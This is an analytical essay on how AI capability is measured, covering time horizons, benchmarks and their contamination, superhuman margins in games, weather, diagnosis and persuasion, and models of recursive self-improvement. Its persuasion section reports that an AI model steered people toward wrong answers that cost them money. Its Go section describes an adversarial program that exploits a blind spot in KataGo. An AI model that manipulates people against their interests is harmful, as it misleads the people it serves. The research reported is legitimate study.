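Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half. Rearranging the formula, as METR (2026) does, gives the task length for any other success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, which corresponds to a β of 1. If β is also 1 for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, that model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

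The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Marcus is right that 50% is not good enough for most jobs. Where results are easy to check, an employer can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, but this helps less than one might expect. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. Retrying would help only on the rest, where it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

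A time horizon is also not the length of time an agent can work alone, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. And a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

### Puzzles, exams and open problems

The ARC Prize Foundation, another non-profit, designs tests that a model cannot pass by relying on memorized training data. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with humans. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

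In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference of about 30 points came from the setup, so when a low score seems to show a limit in a model, the cause may be a poor setup.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning with very difficult questions from over 100 fields. The best score rose from about 5% in January 2025 to about 25% in October 2025, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

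The exam's makers had thrown out questions that the models of 2024 could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The research organisation FutureHouse also estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

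Unsolved mathematical problems can test an AI without an answer key. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives nearly 2n such pairs. Erdős scaled the grid in a way that gives somewhat more, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

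By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had led to a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a map uses polynomials to move every point of a space, and stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

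That counterexample can be verified by checking one map, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many cases. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November with the help of Claude. It dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than the square root of x.

Alpöge is a professional mathematician, so his proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than OpenAI's result is. None of the three results settles whether AI can form fundamentally new concepts, because a clever combination of known ideas can also solve an old problem. But if current systems can only combine known ideas, that limit evidently does not rule out some of the hardest mathematics ever done.

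### Easy questions, robots and judgement

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*. They built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

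We would expect such a drop from small, scattered errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). But the mistakes partly follow a pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues started from known failures, so their exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, but it is still good evidence that the failures persist.

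Controlling a body is harder for AI models. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, though with so few episodes, chance alone could easily move that figure by ten points in either direction. Models built for robots do better on narrower jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept, and people can do a much wider range of work with their hands than packing parts.

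METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate trial in which agents spent up to six days on two papers, both of which experts rejected.

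Training may be the common factor, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the answers. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

METR's time horizons can be compared with company records of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a time horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's 27.

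In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. For agents at Google, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

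Much of the twelvefold gap at 50% may come from how well the humans knew the work. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times faster. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours, most of a working week, might then take a specialist less than three, about a morning's work. METR and OpenAI may therefore both be right.

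### Predictions about what AI cannot do

It is tempting to treat current weaknesses as permanent limits. People have often done so, and several have been wrong within months.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" that learned only from text would never know it. GPT-4 handled such questions easily in March 2023. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm.

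*Proof or Bluff?*, a March 2025 paper by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every model the researchers first tried scored below 5%, and they judged such models inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems.

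Each of these predictions treated one model's failure as evidence about all later models. Petrov and colleagues accurately described the models of the day, but such a description can go out of date in a few months.

Optimists have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists in 2026. Predictions that AI won't be able to do something are also easier to notice when they fail than when they prove right. News outlets report when a model solves a famous problem, but they rarely report that AI still can't do a plumber's job.

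A weakness that persists through several generations of models, despite serious efforts to fix it, is better evidence of a lasting limit than a single bad result. Poor reliability is perhaps the best candidate for such a limit, since Narayanan's team found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over about two years. Visual perception may be another. Even so, models' results on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show a fundamental weakness in March but no longer did in November.

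### Leaked answers and broken tests

High scores can also be misleading. If a model's training data contain test questions or answers, a problem called contamination, the model can score well from memory. This can happen unintentionally because developers train on so much of the web.

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue on theoretical grounds that machines will never match human intelligence, emphasize the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In each problem, a model has to fix a real fault in public software so that the code passes the project's own tests. The top models scored nearly 80%. But in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the results. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official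 solutions from memory.

Memorised solutions raise a score, and broken tests lower it. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a model had trouble with. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a higher score would be a sign of memorisation rather than skill.

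SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, includes private company code that models should not have seen in training. At its release, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference, and nobody knows how large that part is.

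Multiple-choice tests have similar problems. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong answers to each question, and some commercial models could guess the hidden answer. That is hard to explain unless the test was in their training data, a problem known as contamination. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every type of contamination.

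Developers can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith treat all this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

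As they admit, flawed tests do not show that AI lacks an ability, and other evidence is much less likely to be affected by test answers leaking into training data. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Extending the trend by a year

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours grows after m months to

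H(m) = 27 × 2^(m/3.6)

After 12 months this gives 27 × 10.1 ≈ 272 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The result changes a good deal if one alters a single assumption:

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months, 50% success | 272 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 89 hours |
| 80% success, with β = 1 | 68 hours |
| Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 118 or 626 hours |

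The second row uses METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The actual horizon was almost four times as long, though it was measured on a different set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing power that developers use. The November figures don't show that slowdown yet.

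Growth could still level off. Ord notes that exponential growth is often a good model of the start of a process that later levels off, following an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so we cannot tell from the data so far when the levelling off will begin, or at what height.

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's earlier data. METR had treated human completion times as exact, although people differ widely and some tasks had no successful human attempt. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. For instance, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*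 (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

The measured trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Measuring a 272-hour horizon would require tasks of about that length, and paying several professionals to spend seven weeks on each would be very expensive. Most real projects of that length are also unlike METR's tasks, because they involve colleagues and customers who change their minds, and often nobody can say exactly what success would be. The extrapolation assumes that agents that get better at long, well-defined tasks will also get better at such projects.

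As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so the same increase in score can reflect different gains in ability at different points on the scale. This applies to time horizons as well as chess ratings, so time horizons could double steadily while the growth of intelligence speeds up, slows down or stays constant.

Ord makes the more basic point that even an infinite time horizon would not mean human-level intelligence. A model has an infinite horizon if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length, which could happen if it corrected its mistakes as fast as it made them. Such a model could complete enormous software projects but still be unable to fold laundry or design a test that METR's staff would want to use.

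## How far machines surpass the best humans where it can be measured

Time horizons and exams mostly compare machines with ordinary professionals or with an answer key. But in a few fields, the best humans and the best machines are scored on the same scale. These fields give some idea of how far performance can exceed the human level, and how far machines have already exceeded it.

### Chess

The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected score is

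E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, was rated 2840 on 1 May 2026, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The same month, CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. The 952-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^2.38) ≈ 0.004 per game, or about one draw in 120 games and no wins. Stockfish's developers announced further gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19.

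The calculation is rough because the two ratings come from different groups of players. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program, warns that ratings are comparable only within one group, and that humans and programs have played too few official games to link their scales. Ratings also depend on the type of chess. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 for games with shuffled starting positions but 3829 on a list that uses a different set of positions. But even if the true gap is 200 points smaller than it looks, Carlsen would get only about one draw in 38 games.

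The best chess programs are probably close to perfect. In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan considers it plausible that they would score at least 25% against any possible opponent, given enough time and a little randomness in their moves. A score of 25% corresponds to a rating gap of about 190 points, so perfect play would be rated at most about 200 points above Stockfish 17. Regan puts the rating of perfect play between 3500 and 4000. If he is right about the 25%, Stockfish's 952-point lead over Carlsen is more than four-fifths of the gap between Carlsen and perfect play (952 ÷ 1,152 ≈ 0.83).

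Draws support this view. In correspondence chess, players may use computers and think about a move for days. In the world championship that ended in 2022, only one of the 120 games without a forfeit or an obvious clerical error had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a hobbyist, Uski, played two versions of Stockfish against each other. They drew 98 of 100 games, and all 100 when they had twice as much time. Uski's conclusion that chess is solved goes too far, because two versions of one program may have the same blind spots.

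Ord stresses that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A series of 44-point gains is therefore steady progress in Elo but exponential growth in the odds of winning, because each gain multiplies the odds by 10^(44/400) ≈ 1.29. Progress in the expected score against Carlsen has nearly stopped, since another 90 points would raise Stockfish's score only from 99.6% to 99.75%. Ord gives a similar example from engineering, where the average time between a system's failures rises to infinity as its reliability approaches 100%.

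Handicap chess games measure the advantage in pieces instead of points. In November 2025, a program trained to play with missing pieces played 31 slow games without one of its rooks against strong players in Jerusalem. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The organisers estimate that at this speed, giving up a rook makes the match even against an International Master rated about 2400, and giving up a knight makes it even against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

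The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. When leading grandmasters had three minutes plus two seconds a move, the program started without one of its rooks and still won 39 games, lost 9 and drew 11. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. Better play can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, but how large depends heavily on how long the humans have to think.

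### Go

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones before the game starts. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with two extra stones against the program KataGo and won the series 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Two stones are worth about 18 points. Shin had said that humans cannot beat AI in an even game but that he would have the advantage with three stones, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones.

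Three games are weak evidence. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would win such a series about 22% of the time. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, and afterwards he was not confident that he could do it consistently. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who take two stones, according to Lantz's *go lives*, but players in those games have only a minute a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move against Shin, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, so it could probably have played better with more time. The fair handicap for the best human therefore seems to be two or three stones.

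Yet amateurs have beaten such programs without any handicap. In 2022 a team that included researchers from FAR AI, a non-profit, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games. The program got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help.

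The attacking program was otherwise so weak that ordinary amateurs could beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beats almost every amateur who does not know the trick. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because Elo ratings are based on each player having a single strength.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In 2024 researchers tested that defence and two others, and newly trained attackers still won 78% to 91% of their games. KataGo has had two more years of training since, and it is unclear how well a new attacker would do today. Shin beat KataGo without the trick. In his first win he played a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a quarter of the board early, and later cut KataGo's central group in two.

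### Hurricanes and elections

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center write its official forecasts after consulting many computer models, which have included AI models since June 2025. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model on its own predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the official forecasts at five days ahead. It predicted storm strength about as accurately as they did. These results cover only part of one season, but they suggest that on paths, as in chess, people who had the machine's advice would have done better to copy it.

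AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day is extremely useful for evacuating a coast. It is also a modest gain compared with the one in chess, and chaos makes further gains difficult. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

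t = d × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error at the start and E is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. Halving the starting error adds only d days. With d at 1.5, measurements ten times as accurate would add about five days (1.5 × 3.3), which is also roughly what Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found in simulations in 2019. The smallest disturbances grow faster still. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz therefore argued in 1969 that no improvement in measurement could extend detailed forecasts beyond a fixed limit, which researchers usually put at about two weeks.

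The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast may be less firm than it looks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim slightly changed the starting conditions they gave a DeepMind weather model, and its forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But they chose the changes by looking at what the weather later did, so nobody could have made those forecasts in advance. AI models may also underestimate how quickly tiny errors grow.

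Chance plays a similar role in forecasting world events. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on its test, ForecastBench, and the best language model scored 0.101. If the trend continued linearly, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year.

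A small difference in Brier scores can hide a large difference in judgement. Suppose every event on a test has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 80% will score 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on average, and nobody can do better. One who always says 70% will score 0.17. If most of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from this kind of chance, machines can never beat them by much, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but machines could beat them easily if most of it comes from mistakes. Nobody knows how much comes from each, and a machine matching the superforecasters' score would not settle the question.

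### Diagnosis and persuasion

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80% and the doctors on 47%.

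The machine's lead is largest on rare diseases, where memory probably matters most, since no generalist has seen more than a few of them. Access to reference materials also matters. In an early version of the research in 2025, doctors without them got only 20% of the journal's cases right, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. A team of specialists would presumably do better than a generalist with a textbook. The test also leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something.

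The machine's lead is smaller in persuasion. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues measured this lead in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took an online quiz and earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

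People earned less when Claude argued for wrong answers, which is some evidence against the prediction that AI will not outdo humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were not con artists or trial lawyers. Later models may be more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on political opinions by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

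### What sets the margin

These results can be put on a scale like Elo by treating each medical case or quiz taker as an opponent. The gap is then

400 × log₁₀(the machine's odds of success ÷ the human's odds of success)

For the hardest diagnoses, the odds are 83 to 17 and 36 to 64, a gap of about 375 points. The gap is about 260 points for the emergency cases and about 60 for the quiz, compared with about 950 in chess. These numbers are only a rough guide, because cases vary in difficulty and a point in medicine may not mean the same as a point in chess.

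The comparisons also differ because Carlsen is the best chess player alive, while the doctors and persuaders were not the best in their fields. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500, and Carlsen's is 340 points higher, so a program 375 points better than an ordinary grandmaster would be only slightly better than Carlsen. The diagnosis study therefore does not show that AI beats the best diagnosticians by much, or perhaps at all.

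Machines surpass the best humans by the largest margins in chess and Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself, learn each result immediately, and improve for a long time before it nears perfect play. Weather models learn from decades of records, but chaos limits how much they can learn from them. Forecasters of world events have fewer comparable cases to learn from, and chance decides some outcomes. A persuader depends on listeners, who have their own knowledge and can stop listening. The human level seems to have little to do with where machines stop improving, but in some fields there may be little room above it.

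### Why this does not settle who would win a war

Some parts of war can be scored. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, though the program was given its opponent's exact position. A real war also depends on supplies, allies and whether people are willing to keep fighting, and nobody can replay it a million times to learn which decisions mattered. Governing a country is even harder to score, partly because people disagree about what the government should achieve.

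Opponents in a war also react to predictions about them. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner might be unable to predict other agents. The handicap games show how much superior play can offset an opponent's extra pieces in chess. But states, unlike chess players, can recruit allies, change the rules or cut off their opponent's electricity. An enemy might also find a weakness, like KataGo's, that years of ordinary success had not revealed.

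Even a small advantage over humans could be a concern if a machine can use it many times. A casino's advantage at roulette is only a few per cent, but over thousands of bets the casino reliably makes money. A machine slightly better than humans at persuasion or forecasting could have millions of conversations or make thousands of trades a day, so small gains would add up. A small advantage would matter much less in a decision that a state makes only once, such as whether to start a war.

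## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

AI companies now use AI to build better AI, which then helps build its own successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is a large part of why people disagree about when superintelligence might arrive, even when they agree about what current models can do. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, superintelligence could follow within a few years of systems not much better than today's. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, superintelligence may be decades away, even if AI soon does most of the research.

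### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the process start from

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much the rate rises as ability rises. It follows from the equation that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go like this:

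| r | Second doubling | Time to reach 32 times the starting ability | Time to reach 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 31 years | 1,023 years |
| ½ | 1.4 years | 11 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year 11 months | just under 2 years |

When r is 0, greater ability does not help research. When r is ½, ability helps, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. When r is 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With r at 2, the equation gives infinite ability after two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. People who use such models think the equation could fit for a while and then stop fitting.

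The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed the formula

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. Better technology does not directly create more human researchers, but more efficient AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If A is the software's efficiency and C is the available computing power, then L = C × A. With C fixed, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so r is 1 + λ − β.

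Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, r is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. Ord points out that this version describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. This version leaves out whatever AI might gain by making its successors cleverer as well as cheaper to run.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They found that the number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014.

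The arithmetic is more favourable to self-improvement than this suggests. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times (2^4.2 ≈ 18). Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. If AI had done the research and run on the chips, each doubling of density would have supplied far more extra labour than the next one needed. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort yields only about a third of a doubling in productivity. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone does not show whether r is above or below 1.

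Thorstad relies partly on this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion would need growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is rare, and that predicting one requires unusually strong evidence. He adds that progress depends on many components, so the slowest to improve can hold back the rest, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He also observes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

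The point about chess is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence seems fair, and some researchers have tried to supply it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the outcome depends on whether software efficiency doubles more than once each time research effort doubles. They think it may well do so at first, but the data are sparse. Earlier central estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues were above one doubling for computer vision but below one for chess programs.

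Physical limits on chips matter less if most of the gains come from software. But software improvements must also run out eventually, and neither side knows how many are left.

### How long each round takes

In August 2026 Ord pointed out that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, when in fact a developer has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

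If each six-month round raises ability from A to A + A², starting from 1, ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 over two years. It keeps growing faster and faster, but it is finite on every date. The continuous equation with r at 2 and the same initial rate would reach infinity after only six months. Larger improvements per round would still leave ability finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

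Ability can become infinite in a finite time if the rounds of improvement shrink fast enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an example in 1985, in which the researchers are AIs running on the computers they are improving. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and ability would never become infinite.

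Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades, and improving a model's pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Amodei favours waiting periods before companies use a new model for research, which would deliberately lengthen generation times.

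Ord therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion might have several phases. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are about as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, progress levels off at one of the ceilings discussed earlier, which may or may not be far above human ability.

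Self-improvement could still be dangerous. Even if AI gave research only a one-time tenfold speedup, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI systems that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. If experiments are the slow part, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. A large speedup in one component can also have little effect on the whole process. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent made a key component of Gemini 23% faster, as Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%.

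Economists describe the trade-off with a formula such as

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, L is labour, C is computing power, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose C stays fixed while L grows without limit. If ρ is −1, research can never go more than twice as fast as when L and C were equal. If ρ is −0.25, the limit is 16 times. If ρ is above zero, there is no limit.

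In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power, using records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, it could. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, extra labour was of little use without more computers. The data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

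Researchers could also get more from the same computers by choosing better experiments. If AI could design experiments that answered the same questions with half the computation, researchers could run twice as many on the same computers. But people still had the key role in designing experiments at Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

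### Anthropic's acceleration

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

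The main evidence in the public version of the report is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier published figure was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

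METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, when developers began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That earlier speed-up looks more like the effect of a new method than the start of a feedback loop.

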